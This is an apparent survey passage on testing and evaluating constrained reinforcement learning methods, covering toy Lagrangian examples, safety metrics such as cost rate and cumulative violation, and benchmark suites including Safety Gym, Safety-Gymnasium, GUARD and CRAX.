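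A deterministic policy always makes the same choice in the same state. Always choosing A costs 50, which breaks the limit, so the only deterministic policy left is to choose B every time and earn 4. Problems without constraints always have a deterministic optimum, so it is easy to overlook that the optimum under a constraint may have to be random. The usual exact method for problems without constraints is backward induction, which starts from the last step and works back, picking the best action in each state. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* points out that this method can't be used to find an optimum that may have to be random.

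*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) warns against treating the problem as an ordinary one by using the correct multiplier as a fixed fine, a mistake it calls the scalarization fallacy. A and B tie at 0.12, as the two routes in the invented arena did at 0.05, so a solver may return A, B or any mixture of them. A tester who takes this shortcut could mark a correct program as wrong.

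Testing only at a limit of 25 isn't enough, because choosing A or B with equal probability is correct at that limit. An untrained network that does this would pass. The tester should therefore try several limits.

| Limit $d$ | Probability of A | Reward | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.12 or more |
| 10 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0.5 | 7 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 0.8 | 8.8 | 0.12 |
| 60 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

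Different errors show up in different rows. A program that can learn only deterministic policies may get the right results at limits of 0 and 60, but it must fail at the three in between. If the multiplier starts at 0 and has the wrong sign, it stays at 0 for every limit up to 40, and the agent always chooses A. At a limit of 60, the multiplier rises when it shouldn't, until the agent needlessly switches to B. An evaluation script that always takes the policy's most likely action would give even a perfect policy a score of 4 at a limit of 10.

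The one-step case can't show whether a program confuses cost per step with cost per episode, because the two are equal. To check this, the tester can offer the same choice twice in each episode and keep the limit at 25 for the whole episode. The limit then allows the agent to choose A an average of 0.5 times per episode, for a reward of $8 + 0.5 \times 6 = 11$. A program that wrongly applied the limit to each step would earn 14 at a cost of 50. Several policies earn 11 within the limit. For example, the agent can choose A a quarter of the time at both steps, or half the time at the first step and never at the second. The tester should therefore compare rewards and costs, not action probabilities.

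### Right on average, wrong at the end

Suppose a learner switches immediately between A and B as the multiplier changes, like the agent in the invented arena. Let the multiplier start at 0.10 with a step size of 0.002. A scores $10 - 5 = 5$, which beats B's 4, so the learner plays A. The cost is 25 over the limit, so the multiplier rises by 0.05 to 0.15. Now A scores 2.5, so the learner plays B, whose cost is 25 under the limit. The multiplier goes back to 0.10, and the cycle repeats forever.

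Over any even number of rounds, the average reward is 7 and the average cost is 25, as in the optimum, but no single round's policy is optimal. The saved policy has twice the permitted cost if training stops after a round of A, and earns 4 instead of 7 if it stops after a round of B. A test on this example should therefore score the last policy by itself.

The mathematical guarantees for Lagrangian methods often have the same gap. Lu and colleagues explain that these guarantees typically cover a mixture policy, which stores every policy from training and draws one at random for each use. In the example, this gives the correct average. But storing every policy takes a lot of memory, and any single one of them may break the limit badly. People normally use the last policy, which the guarantee doesn't cover. Moskovitz and colleagues say that averaging the networks' weights doesn't solve the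 problem either.

Lu and colleagues ran a test much like the one above. One action earned a reward of 1 and the other earned 0, but only the second contributed to a quantity that had to average at least 0.7. The right answer was therefore to choose the first action 30% of the time. An established method that adjusts a policy and a multiplier together kept oscillating over 1,000 updates, while theirs settled on the right answer.

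Their method adds a bonus for randomness, known as entropy regularisation. With a bonus of strength $\tau$, the best policy in the A and B example chooses A with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(6 - 50\lambda)/\tau}}.$$

This probability changes smoothly with the multiplier instead of jumping between 0 and 1. With $\tau = 1$ and the same start and step size as before, the probability of A goes from 0.73 to 0.46 to 0.51 before settling at one half. However, the bonus can change the known answer. At a limit of 10, the right probability is still 0.2, but the multiplier should now settle at about 0.148 instead of 0.12.

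Moskovitz and colleagues use an even smaller test, in which one player chooses $x$ to make $xy$ small and the other chooses $y$ to make it large. The solution is $x = y = 0$. If both players take ordinary gradient steps of size $\eta$ at the same time, the squared distance from the solution grows by a factor of $1 + \eta^2$ at each step, so they spiral outwards. *ReLOAD* fixes this by having each player use twice its current gradient minus its previous one. If only one player does this, the pair circles the solution without reaching it, so the test would reveal that a programmer had changed the multiplier's update but forgotten the policy's.

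The same problem appears with neural networks. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walker to walk while keeping its height below a limit. Learning looked stable when averaged over several seeds, but in a single run the walker alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground.

### Reference policies

For larger tasks, nobody can compute the optimum, but a few simple policies provide reference points for interpreting a score. An unconstrained baseline such as PPO shows roughly how much reward is available and whether an agent that ignores the safety limit would exceed it.

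An unconstrained baseline doesn't give a ceiling on reward. A constraint can never raise the best possible reward, but a trained baseline usually falls short of it. On the six constrained Safety Gym tasks with the point robot, Ray and colleagues found that TRPO, which also ignores cost, earned about 44% more reward than PPO. Even CPO, which is designed to limit cost, matched PPO's reward, although it exceeded the cost limit. So if a constrained method beats the baseline, the method may have a bug or the baseline may be weak.

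A weak baseline can also make a limit seem to have no effect. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms*, a documentation page on methods that reuse stored experience, reports that these methods broke no limit on a humanoid speed task after one million steps. It suggests that the agent may not have learned to run by then, so the published scores for that task come from three million steps. On the *CRAX* task that limits a humanoid's height, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO stayed within the cost limit but SAC, another unconstrained method, exceeded it, so someone who ran only PPO would have concluded that the constraint made no difference.

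A random policy needs no training, so its score depends only on the environment and the scoring code. If its scores on two installations of the same task differ by more than chance would explain, the environment or scoring code must differ between them. A random policy also shows how much an agent can achieve by accident. Ray and colleagues designed their four-legged robot, Doggo, so that random actions should keep it upright and move it around a little, which means that movement alone is not evidence of learning.

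A policy that does nothing is the reference for identifying methods that meet the cost limit without doing the task. On the six constrained tasks with Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian's average violation was about 2% of plain PPO's, but its reward rounded to 0% of PPO's. A version of Sauté in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* had an average cost of 6.2 on a button-pressing task, well within the limit of 25, but its reward was −2.0. A robot that never moved would have earned about 0, since the reward comes from approaching and pressing buttons. However, standing still may incur costs, because some of these tasks contain moving objects that could hit the robot, so the tester should measure this policy's cost instead of assuming that it is zero.

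### Testing ordinary learning first

Safety Gym includes nine tasks with no hazards, one for each combination of its three robots and three jobs (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box). Ray and colleagues provide them for debugging ordinary reinforcement learning separately from safety. If PPO can't learn to reach a goal when there are no hazards, the Lagrange multiplier that enforces the safety constraint isn't the cause.

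The same tasks can also test the constrained code more strictly. When cost is always zero, most of the methods in the previous section should behave like ordinary ones. A Lagrange multiplier that starts at zero stays there, CRPO takes only reward steps, and Sauté's budget never shrinks. PPO-Lagrangian should therefore learn about as well as PPO with the same settings. If it gets clearly less reward, some part of the safety code is interfering when it should have no effect. Runs without cost also test whether the code handles a cost gradient of exactly zero. Programmers may forget this case, which CSPO handles with the constant $\varepsilon$.

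These nine tasks can't show whether the constraint works, because a program that never passes the cost to the learning algorithm would still do well on all of them.

### Reproduced scores

Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023), who introduced the library in *OmniSafe*, state that they tested its algorithms for consistency with the results in the original papers. The comparison they print as evidence covers seven unconstrained methods, which they ran against two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. These are some of the average rewards for PPO and SAC:

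| Method and robot | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ant | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| PPO, half-cheetah | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |
| PPO, walker | 3,806 | 3,748 | 3,304 |
| SAC, ant | 5,456 | 6,012 | 2,405 |
| SAC, half-cheetah | 11,489 | 12,084 | 7,768 |
| SAC, walker | 4,419 | 4,619 | 3,907 |

Ji and colleagues treat the comparison as a reason to trust all their implementations. This is fair for SAC, because OmniSafe's and Tianshou's scores are within about 11% of each other on all six robots. It is much less convincing for PPO, where OmniSafe's score is more than twice that of Stable-Baselines3 on the ant and little more than half of Tianshou's on the half-cheetah. A badly broken program would be unlikely to get high scores, but high scores alone don't show that an implementation reproduces a known result.

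The gaps in scores don't prove that anyone's code is wrong. Stable-Baselines3 uses settings tailored to each task, while OmniSafe uses the same settings throughout. Training length also affects scores. OmniSafe's PPO scores 4,296 on the ant task in this comparison and 5,978 in the library's table of ten-million-step runs.

Published numbers can also contain mistakes. OmniSafe's documentation gives SAC's reward on the hopper, a one-legged robot, as 3,597.70 in one table and 3,537.70 in another, with the same standard deviation. For Tianshou on the walker, it lists the same average, 3,372.59, for two methods but different standard deviations, which looks like a copying error.

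For constrained methods, OmniSafe publishes rewards and costs at a cost limit of 25, but no outside scores for comparison. The general pattern can still be compared with the original Safety Gym results, where CPO usually exceeded the limit and Lagrangian methods mostly met it. In OmniSafe's results, CPO's average cost is below 25 on all six speed-limit tasks but above it on all eight navigation tasks, so a second implementation shows the same weakness. However, OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian also exceeded the limit on five of the eight navigation tasks. Its costs varied a lot between runs, so this is only weak evidence that the two sets of results really disagree.

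### The ant-velocity check in *CRAX*

Tomilin and colleagues made a more careful comparison for constrained learning. Most of the tasks that *CRAX* inherited from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, are deliberately harder than the originals, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable. The exception is a task in which a four-legged ant runs under a speed limit. This task consists of little more than a standard robot model and the value of the limit, so the two versions can be matched closely.

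Tomilin and colleagues trained the ant in Safety-Gymnasium with OmniSafe's PPO-Lagrangian and in *CRAX* with their own implementation. Both setups used the same speed threshold, a cost limit of 25, two million steps and ten seeds. To put the rewards on the same scale, they switched off reward scaling in *CRAX* and fixed its episodes at 1,000 steps. They did not remove differences in how the physics engines handle contact with the ground, in network size, or in how the programs treat actions outside the allowed range.

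Both setups reached a reward close to 3,000, with cost oscillating around 25, but *CRAX* levelled off after about 1.0 million steps and Safety-Gymnasium after about 1.9 million. A comparison at one million steps would therefore have shown a mismatch. *CRAX* also overshot the cost limit less.

The largest difference, which did not show in the final scores, was at the start of training, when the untrained policy's reward was about −175 in Safety-Gymnasium and −10 in *CRAX*. Tomilin and colleagues attribute this to how the two programs handle actions. Their program squashes each action into the allowed range before the simulator calculates the penalty for effort. OmniSafe passes on the raw action, so the ant is penalized for effort that the simulator then cuts off.

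Tomilin and colleagues call the comparison a sanity check and don't claim that the two versions match step for step. That seems right. The comparison is good evidence that this task and their PPO-Lagrangian contain no major errors, but it covers only one robot and one of their seven safe methods.

Even for PPO-Lagrangian, a reward near 3,000 does little to distinguish it from other methods. In OmniSafe's results for the same ant task, twelve of the sixteen constrained methods finish between 2,900 and 3,300, presumably because the speed limit caps their reward. A program labeled PPO-Lagrangian that actually ran FOCOPS would score about the same.

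### When two errors cancel

A program with two mistakes can still produce a matching score. Suppose a program records only half the cost in the one-step example, so that A appears to cost 25, and a separate bug halves the limit to 12.5. The program still chooses A half the time and earns 7 at a true cost of 25, which is the correct result.

Suppose someone moves the program to a new domain with the same rewards and costs, and enters the limit of 25 in a way that avoids the second bug. The recorded cost of always choosing A is 25, although the true cost is 50. Because the recorded cost is within the limit, the program chooses A every time.

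The multiplier would have revealed the problem in the original test, because with both bugs it settles at 0.24 instead of 0.12. On a large benchmark task, nobody knows the correct multiplier, so the tester needs a separate check on the recorded cost, such as replaying a few episodes and counting the unsafe steps by hand.

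## Measuring reward and safety together

Even when the recorded costs are right, the tester has to reduce each training run to a few numbers. An ordinary reinforcement learning run gives one reward curve, where higher is better, but a constrained run also gives a cost curve. An agent can often earn more reward by incurring more cost, so neither curve means much without the other.

In 2019, researchers had no agreed way to measure reward and safety together. Ray and colleagues report that some compared cost curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted how often the agent entered an unsafe state during training.

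### The Safety Gym protocol

Ray and colleagues proposed three numbers for each run. The final return $J_R$ and the final cost $J_C$ are the average total reward and cost per episode at the end of training. The third number, the cost rate, covers the whole of training:

$$\rho_c = \frac{\text{sum of all costs during training}}{\text{total number of training steps}}.$$

If episodes last $T_{ep}$ steps, the average cost of a training episode is $\rho_c T_{ep}$, which is within the limit $d$ if $\rho_c T_{ep} \le d$. With 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25, the cost rate $\rho_c$ has to be at most 0.025.

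They also gave a rule for ranking agents, under which any agent whose final cost is over the limit ranks below every agent within it, however much reward it earns. If two agents are within the limit and have trained for the same number of steps, one ranks higher if it has a higher return or a lower cost rate and is at least as good on the other measure. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, the rule doesn't rank them.

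The rule can turn a tiny difference in cost into a large difference in rank. On the easiest goal task in *CRAX*, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPO-Lagrangian had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe only if its cost is below 25, so FOCOPS failed. Under the Safety Gym rule, FOCOPS would also rank below a robot that stood still and touched nothing. Ray and colleagues are more lenient when comparing algorithms across many tasks, accepting an average violation "within noise of zero". A test report should give the cost as well as whether the policy passed.

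The meaning of "final" also varies between studies. Tomilin and colleagues run the last policy for 128 evaluation episodes. Wagner and colleagues average over the most recent 50 training episodes, and Belouadah and colleagues summarise the last 100 epochs, the last fifth of their training. If a method's cost swings between 0 and 50, a summary of the last 100 epochs would probably be near 25, while a test of the last policy could give 0 or 50.

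### Comparing scores across tasks

Raw rewards can't sensibly be averaged across tasks, because the tasks with the biggest numbers would decide the result. In *CRAX*, PPO earns about 37 on the easiest goal task and over 5,000 on the easiest humanoid ones. Ray and colleagues therefore divide each score by what unconstrained PPO reached in the same environment $E$:

$$\bar J_R = \frac{J_R}{J_R^E}, \qquad \bar M_C = \frac{\max(0,\; J_C - d)}{\max(\varepsilon,\; J_C^E - d)}, \qquad \bar\rho_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E}.$$

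The superscript marks PPO's scores, and $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. Suppose PPO finishes with a return of 20, a cost of 75 and a cost rate of 0.08, and a constrained method finishes with a return of 12, a cost of 30 and a cost rate of 0.032. With a cost limit of 25, the constrained method's normalised return is 0.6, its normalised violation is $5/50 = 0.1$ and its normalised cost rate is 0.4.

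Because the violation is never negative, a method can't make up for breaking the limit on one task or seed by being very safe on another. If one run finishes with a cost of 20 and another with 30, their average cost is 25, but their average normalised violation in this example is 0.05. A small positive value is therefore normal for a method whose cost varies around the limit.

The violation formula doesn't work when PPO stays within the limit. On the easiest *CRAX* task that limits a humanoid's height, PPO's final cost was 20.2. The denominator would be $10^{-6}$, so a method with a cost of 26 would get a normalised violation of one million, which would dominate the average across tasks. Anyone who uses the formula on new tasks should first check that PPO exceeds the limit on all of them.

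The Safety Gym averages illustrate the ranking rule. Across all 18 constrained tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher normalised return than PPO-Lagrangian (0.33 against 0.24) but was less safe during training, with a cost rate of 0.265 against 0.245, so neither ranks above the other. On the six tasks with the point robot, TRPO-Lagrangian ranks higher because it had both a higher return (0.57 against 0.35) and a marginally lower cost rate (0.274 against 0.278).

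### Cost over the whole of training

Ray and colleagues call their choice of cost rate as a safety measure "nonobvious and potentially controversial". They mainly argue that a lower rate means fewer unsafe events. They count all costs, including those within the limit, because the same number of unsafe events typically carries the same risk. A rate also allows comparisons between runs of different lengths, although they warn that averaging over a much longer run could hide a bad start. They also caution that a run with wild swings in cost can have the same rate as a steady one, even though the first is clearly worse.

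Tomilin and colleagues instead measure only the excess over the limit. If $\hat C(t)$ is the average episode cost after $t$ training steps, and training runs from $T_0$ to $T_1$, the cumulative violation is

$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\bigl(\hat C(t) - d,\; 0\bigr)\, dt.$$

This is the average excess during training, as a fraction of the limit. The following invented runs all have 1,000-step episodes and a limit of 25.

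| Cost per episode | Final cost | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 throughout | 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 0 for the first half, then 50 | 50 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 50 for the first half, then 0 | 0 | 0.025 | 0.5 |
| 5 throughout | 5 | 0.005 | 0 |

In the second run, cost is 25 over the limit for half of training, so the average excess is 12.5, or half the limit. Yet its cost rate is the same as that of a run that never broke the limit. Cumulative violation also fails to distinguish some runs that differ in safety. It is the same for the second and third runs, although one ends with a dangerous policy and the other with a harmless one. It is also zero for both steady runs, although one had five times as many unsafe events.

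A tester therefore needs all three measures. The cost rate tracks the damage most directly when an agent learns on a real machine, while the final cost matters more when it learns in a simulator.

Cumulative violation also depends on the limit, because it is the excess as a fraction of the limit. An excess of 10 counts as 0.4 when the limit is 25 and as 2 when the limit is 5. The formula is undefined when the limit is zero.

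### What an average hides

Suppose a tester runs a trained policy for 100 episodes. In 95 of them the cost is 0. In the other five, the robot spends half its time in a hazard, and the cost is 500. The average is 25, so the policy passes with the same score as a policy whose cost is 25 in every episode.

Two simple measures reveal the difference. If $C_i$ is the cost of episode $i$ out of $N$, they are

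$$\text{share of safe episodes} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[C_i \le d], \qquad \text{worst violation} = \max\bigl(0,\; \max_i C_i - d\bigr),$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The erratic policy scores 95% and 475, and the steady one scores 100% and 0.

The worst violation observed depends on how many episodes the tester runs. A policy that goes badly wrong in 5% of episodes has a 36% chance of showing no failure in 20 episodes, an 8% chance in 50 and about a 0.1% chance in 128. Extra episodes can raise the worst violation but never lower it, so every method should be tested on the same number. The average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, which is 500 here, is a less erratic measure. Ray and colleagues mention that a designer could constrain this kind of average directly.

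Wagner and colleagues use a stricter measure, safety probability, which is the share of episodes with no cost. With a cost limit of 25, a policy that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode would count as safe in 100% of episodes but have a safety probability of 0%.

In their results on a hard goal task with the point robot, SB-TRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian had almost the same average cost, at 18 and 17, but 68% of SB-TRPO's episodes were free of violations, compared with 79% of TRPO-Lagrangian's. Dividing each average cost by the share of unsafe episodes gives about 56 per unsafe episode for SB-TRPO and 81 for TRPO-Lagrangian, so TRPO-Lagrangian's failures were worse, though less frequent. TRPO-Lagrangian is the safer of the two if any contact with a hazard is a disaster, but there is little difference between them if the damage grows with time in the hazard.

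The same study combines reward and safety in a single number, safe reward, which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero. On the same task, FOCOPS earned an ordinary reward of 6.5, but only 34% of its episodes were free of violations, and its safe reward was 2.2. SB-TRPO had an ordinary reward of 2.4 and a safe reward of 1.6. FOCOPS has the higher safe reward despite violations in about two thirds of its episodes, so safe reward is no substitute for safety probability.

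When returns are negative, unsafe episodes can also improve a method's safe reward, because their returns are replaced with zero. For example, CPO's reward on this task was −1.5, but its safe reward was −1.3. Wagner and colleagues limit the problem by highlighting a best score only if the method has a positive safe reward and a safety probability of at least 50%.

### How often a method breaks the limit and how fast it recovers

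Belouadah and colleagues introduced three measures of how often a method exceeds the cost limit during training and how well it recovers. Violation frequency is the share of training epochs in which average cost is over the limit. Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until cost is back within the limit. Reward preservation measures how much reward the method keeps while it recovers, and a value of 1 means it lost none.

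Any one of the three measures can be misleading on its own. A run that is over the limit in every second epoch has a time to safety of 1 epoch but a violation frequency of 50%. A run with a single violation lasting 10 epochs out of 100 has a time to safety of 10 epochs and a violation frequency of 10%. A method could also recover immediately by making the robot stop moving, which would give a very short time to safety but very poor reward preservation.

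The definitions also leave out some violations. Violation frequency covers only the period after the first 30% of training. If cost is 60 during the first 30% and 20 afterwards, the violation frequency is zero, although the cumulative violation is 0.42. The definition of time to safety doesn't cover a violation that continues until training stops, and dropping such cases would make a method that never recovers look better than it is. All three measures use cost averaged over an epoch, which is 20,000 steps, or 20 full-length episodes. An epoch with one episode at a cost of 500 and 19 with no cost therefore counts as safe.

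Belouadah and colleagues used these measures to check whether CSPO corrects cautiously where cost is very sensitive to changes in the policy, as they designed it to. On the humanoid task, it took an average of 2.3 epochs to recover where sensitivity was low and 6.2 where it was high, with reward preservation of 1.00 and 0.99 respectively. These results fit the design, but 6.2 epochs is about 124,000 steps spent over the cost limit, which would be a long time on a real robot.

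### Fast learning with more violations

Tomilin and colleagues pair cumulative violation with a measure of how quickly a method learns, which they call reward efficiency:

$$\text{RewEff} = \frac{\text{average of } \hat R(t) \text{ over training}}{\hat R^\star}.$$

Here $\hat R(t)$ is the average episode reward after $t$ steps, and $\hat R^\star$ is the highest final reward any constrained method reached on that task. A method that reached this reward immediately would score 1, and one that climbed to it in a straight line from zero would score 0.5. The score is relative, so adding a constrained method with a higher final reward lowers the other methods' scores.

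They calculated both measures for four methods on the easiest level of each task. P3O learned fastest on average, with a reward efficiency of 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID version. It was faster than both on five of the eight tasks. But it had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method broke the limit, except the one in which the point robot drives in a circle.

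Final scores can completely hide overshoot during training. On the humanoid speed task, P3O badly overshot the cost limit while training, but its final cost was only 19.3. Someone choosing a method from the final scores would have no reason to think P3O unsuitable for learning on a real robot.

P3O's speed and its violations may both come from a weak early penalty, which leaves the agent free to pursue reward. In these experiments, the penalty coefficient started at 0.01 and grew by 10% at a time, so it needed 49 increases to reach 1. The experiments don't test this explanation, and a different schedule might change both results.

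PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version finished with similar scores, but the PID version had a lower cumulative violation on every task where either broke the limit. This supports the case for PID control, although *Saute RL* found no significant benefit from it in its comparison.

A low cumulative violation isn't always a good sign. On the humanoid speed task, FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods that never exceeded the limit, but it had barely learned to move, and its final reward was 228, compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. A cumulative violation of zero also means little on the two tasks where plain PPO finishes within the limit and none of the four methods exceeded it.

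### How the limit changes a comparison

Tomilin and colleagues tested PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35 and found that it earned less reward as the limit tightened. They didn't repeat the test with the other methods, so it's unclear whether the methods would rank differently under different limits.

Changing the cost limit could easily change which method ranks higher. On the easiest goal task, the version of PPO that subtracts cost from reward earned a reward of 27.1 at a cost of 10.2. It takes no limit as input, so it would score the same at limits of 15, 25 or 35. PPO-Lagrangian earned 34.3 at a limit of 25 and earns less at 15. If its reward at 15 fell below 27.1, the simpler method would rank higher.

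A sound comparison of methods at different cost limits requires retraining every method at each limit, not just scoring old runs against a new one. Policies trained for a limit of 25 often end up with a cost close to 25, so they would fail at 15 even if the same method could meet that limit after retraining. They would pass at 35, but without using the extra cost they were allowed.

### Is a limit of zero fair?

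Wagner and colleagues gave all ten of their baselines a cost limit of zero. A good argument for this is that cost is never negative, so average cost can be zero only if practically every episode is free of violations. With this limit, a method built to limit average cost is, in theory, solving the right problem. A limit of 25 would be the wrong target if a single collision is a catastrophe.

However, some of these methods work very differently when the limit is zero. Suppose cost stays at 5 and the Lagrange multiplier has a step size of 0.01. With a limit of 25, the multiplier falls by 0.20 at each update until it reaches zero. With a limit of zero, it rises by 0.05 at each update, gaining 5 over 100 updates. Wagner and colleagues point out that because the multiplier never falls when the limit is zero, the results are very sensitive to its starting value. But they ran the baselines with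 the default settings of SafePO, the library that supplied the code, and those settings may well suit the more usual positive limits better. The methods can't be compared at a limit of 25 either, because SB-TRPO doesn't directly support positive limits.

The results only partly support the concern that a limit of zero makes TRPO-Lagrangian too cautious. On the hard goal task, it had more violation-free episodes than SB-TRPO but a safe reward of only 0.09, compared with 1.6 for SB-TRPO, which looks like excessive caution. On a task where a car drives in a circle, though, TRPO-Lagrangian had a higher safe reward than SB-TRPO (11 compared with 7.5) and a lower safety probability (81% compared with 99%).

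Wagner and colleagues also retrained the baselines with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the baselines became much less safe without earning much more reward. On the harder ones, reward rose modestly and safety clearly fell. This is decent evidence that the zero limit wasn't the only reason the baselines did poorly. But 15 is far from zero, and a limit of 1 or 2 would let the multiplier come down again while allowing very few violations. A fairer test would be to retune each baseline at several small limits and compare the best versions on safety probability and safe reward, neither of which depends on the training limit.

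The comparison is fair for an engineer who wants to know the effect of setting an existing method's limit to zero. It isn't evidence that the older methods are worse at keeping average cost below a positive limit, which is what most of their designers intended.

A limit of zero also makes the Safety Gym ranking rule almost useless. On the hard goal task, every method, including SB-TRPO, had some cost, so they would all fail. On a task that limits the speed of a one-legged robot, CPO had an average cost of 0 and SB-TRPO had 0.00028, or one unsafe step in about 3,600 episodes. The rule would rank CPO first because of that difference alone.

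## Standard task suites and what they have shown

All these measures depend on the task. A badly chosen task can make a good method look unsafe or a useless one look safe. Researchers therefore compare methods on shared collections of tasks, called suites. Most of the widely used suites for constrained learning derive from Safety Gym, and results on them have overturned an early conclusion about which methods work best.

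### What makes a suite useful

A useful suite changes the layout every episode, because an agent in a fixed arena can memorise one safe route. Safety Gym prevents this by shuffling its layouts. Ray and colleagues complained that agents could do well on many earlier benchmarks, including the Atari games, with little or no generalisation.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested eight constrained methods on tasks with and without shuffled layouts. On the six speed-limit tasks, which have no layout to shuffle, average cost exceeded its limit in only 4 of the 48 combinations of method and task. On 20 of the easier navigation tasks, where layouts vary, it exceeded its limit in 87 of 160. The two groups also differ in other ways, so shuffled layouts may not fully explain the difference. Still, a suite of only speed-limit tasks would have made almost every method look safe.

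Safety Gym does not reserve any layouts for testing, although its tools make this easy. The layouts used for training and for the final scores have the same number and types of objects.

A suite also needs several levels of difficulty. Researchers can try out ideas quickly on easy tasks, while hard tasks leave room for better methods to score higher. But if a task is too hard, researchers can't use it to choose between methods. On the harder goal task for Safety-Gymnasium's four-legged robot, PPO earned a reward of 42.0, but none of the eight constrained methods earned more than 0.3.

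The cost limit also has to be one that an agent would exceed if it only maximized reward. Ray and colleagues ran PPO and TRPO, which ignore the limit, partly to check that their tasks were not safe by default. In *CRAX*, PPO finished within the limit on 3 of the 24 combinations of task and level. On two of these, it earned more reward than any constrained method that stayed within the limit, so it counted as the winner.

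Task suites that offer the same task with several robot bodies help testers locate failures. If a method succeeds with a robot that is easy to steer but fails with one that has to walk, the tester knows to look at how the method combines walking with staying safe.

### Safety Gym and the suites that followed

Safety Gym combines each of three robots with the goal, button and pushing jobs. The Point robot has one control for turning and another for driving. Car has two separately driven wheels, which it must coordinate even to go straight, and Doggo has four legs with three controls each. Each of the nine combinations comes in three versions, with no dangers, some dangers or many dangers. The versions without dangers are the debugging tasks described earlier, and the other 18 are the constrained tasks. For researchers with little computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend six of these,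 which together cover every robot, every job and both levels of danger.

The robot faces several kinds of danger. It can drive through hazards and knock vases aside, but pillars stop it. In the button tasks, the wrong buttons look like the right one, and moving objects called gremlins may hit the robot even if it stands still.

By 2023, Safety Gym depended on a software package that no longer received updates. Ji and colleagues, several of whom also built OmniSafe, rewrote the suite without this package and named the new version Safety-Gymnasium. It adds a racing car and an ant, tasks with speed limits, better camera images and tasks in which several agents each control part of one body. In another new task, two simulated hands must throw and catch a ball while keeping a forefinger joint within 10 degrees of its centre, half its normal range. The suite comes with SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms.

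Ji and colleagues also adjusted the Point and Car models because the robots shook too much. Scores for these robots are therefore not strictly comparable between the two suites, even at the same task and level.

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) widened the range of robots and dangers. The paper describes eight robots, including a drone and two robot arms, but gives a total of 11, presumably counting Safety Gym's three. New tasks include chasing targets that move away and keeping intruders out of a circle. The pushing task uses a ball instead of a box, which is harder because the ball can roll away. GUARD also adds "ghosts", dangerous areas that move slowly towards the robot. It provides 72 ready-made tasks, and all its methods share the same TRPO base, so differences in their scores come mainly from how they handle cost.

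Zhao and colleagues report that most constrained methods in GUARD were safer with eight ghosts than with eight stationary hazards, but this may only reflect plain TRPO's higher cost with ghosts. They measure each method's cost as a fraction of TRPO's, which was higher with ghosts for every robot. For example, if TRPO's cost rose from 50 to 100 and a constrained method's cost rose from 10 to 15, the fraction would fall from 0.20 to 0.15, even though the constrained robot would be in danger more often.

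CRAX's main contribution is speed, which it gains by running the physics and the learning together on a graphics processor. On three tasks it shares with Safety-Gymnasium, its top speed was 25 to 180 times higher. Tomilin and colleagues completed their full evaluation in two weeks on one processor and estimate that Safety-Gymnasium would have needed almost a year. The advantage depends on running thousands of copies of the environment at once, and with only a few, Safety-Gymnasium is faster.

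Half of CRAX's eight tasks are new. In these four, a humanoid moves forward under a low ceiling, a two-legged robot steps between hazards on a path, a six-legged spider walks with some feet off the ground, and an arm reaches for a target without crossing flat hazards. Each task has three levels, which differ mainly in one parameter. For the humanoid, the maximum height of its centre of mass falls from 1.30 metres to 1.15 and then 1.00.

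Several smaller suites have narrower purposes. safe-control-gym covers simple systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart and small drones. Ji and colleagues note that it lets testers disturb the robot's inputs or alter its physical properties. Bullet-Safety-Gym offers navigation tasks with a small range of robots. HASARD uses the engine of a first-person shooter game to test safe learning from images.

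### How CPO lost its lead

When Joshua Achiam and colleagues published CPO in 2017, their comparison favoured it over a Lagrangian method, whose constraint violations spiked when the four-legged robot learned to run. Two years later, Achiam and two co-authors published the Safety Gym paper, in which Lagrangian methods did better than CPO.

Ray and colleagues ran CPO and two Lagrangian methods on all 18 constrained tasks, with three seeds per task and a cost limit of 25. The table gives average returns and violations as fractions of PPO's.

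| Tasks | CPO return | CPO violation | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian violation | TRPO-Lagrangian return | TRPO-Lagrangian violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.331 | 0.018 |
| Point (6) | 1.005 | 0.353 | 0.348 | 0.054 | 0.565 | 0.014 |
| Car (6) | 0.794 | 0.361 | 0.373 | 0.004 | 0.374 | 0.022 |
| Doggo (6) | 0.552 | 1.065 | 0.0 | 0.021 | 0.054 | 0.019 |

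CPO earned more than three times as much reward as PPO-Lagrangian, but its excess over the limit was 59% of that of PPO, which is unconstrained. The Lagrangian methods were close to the limit on average. TRPO-Lagrangian is the fairest comparison because CPO is a constrained form of TRPO, and the safety gap between those two is just as wide as the gap between CPO and PPO-Lagrangian.

The Doggo tasks account for about three fifths of CPO's average violation. Without them, the average would be 0.36, still about 12 times PPO-Lagrangian's on the same 12 tasks.

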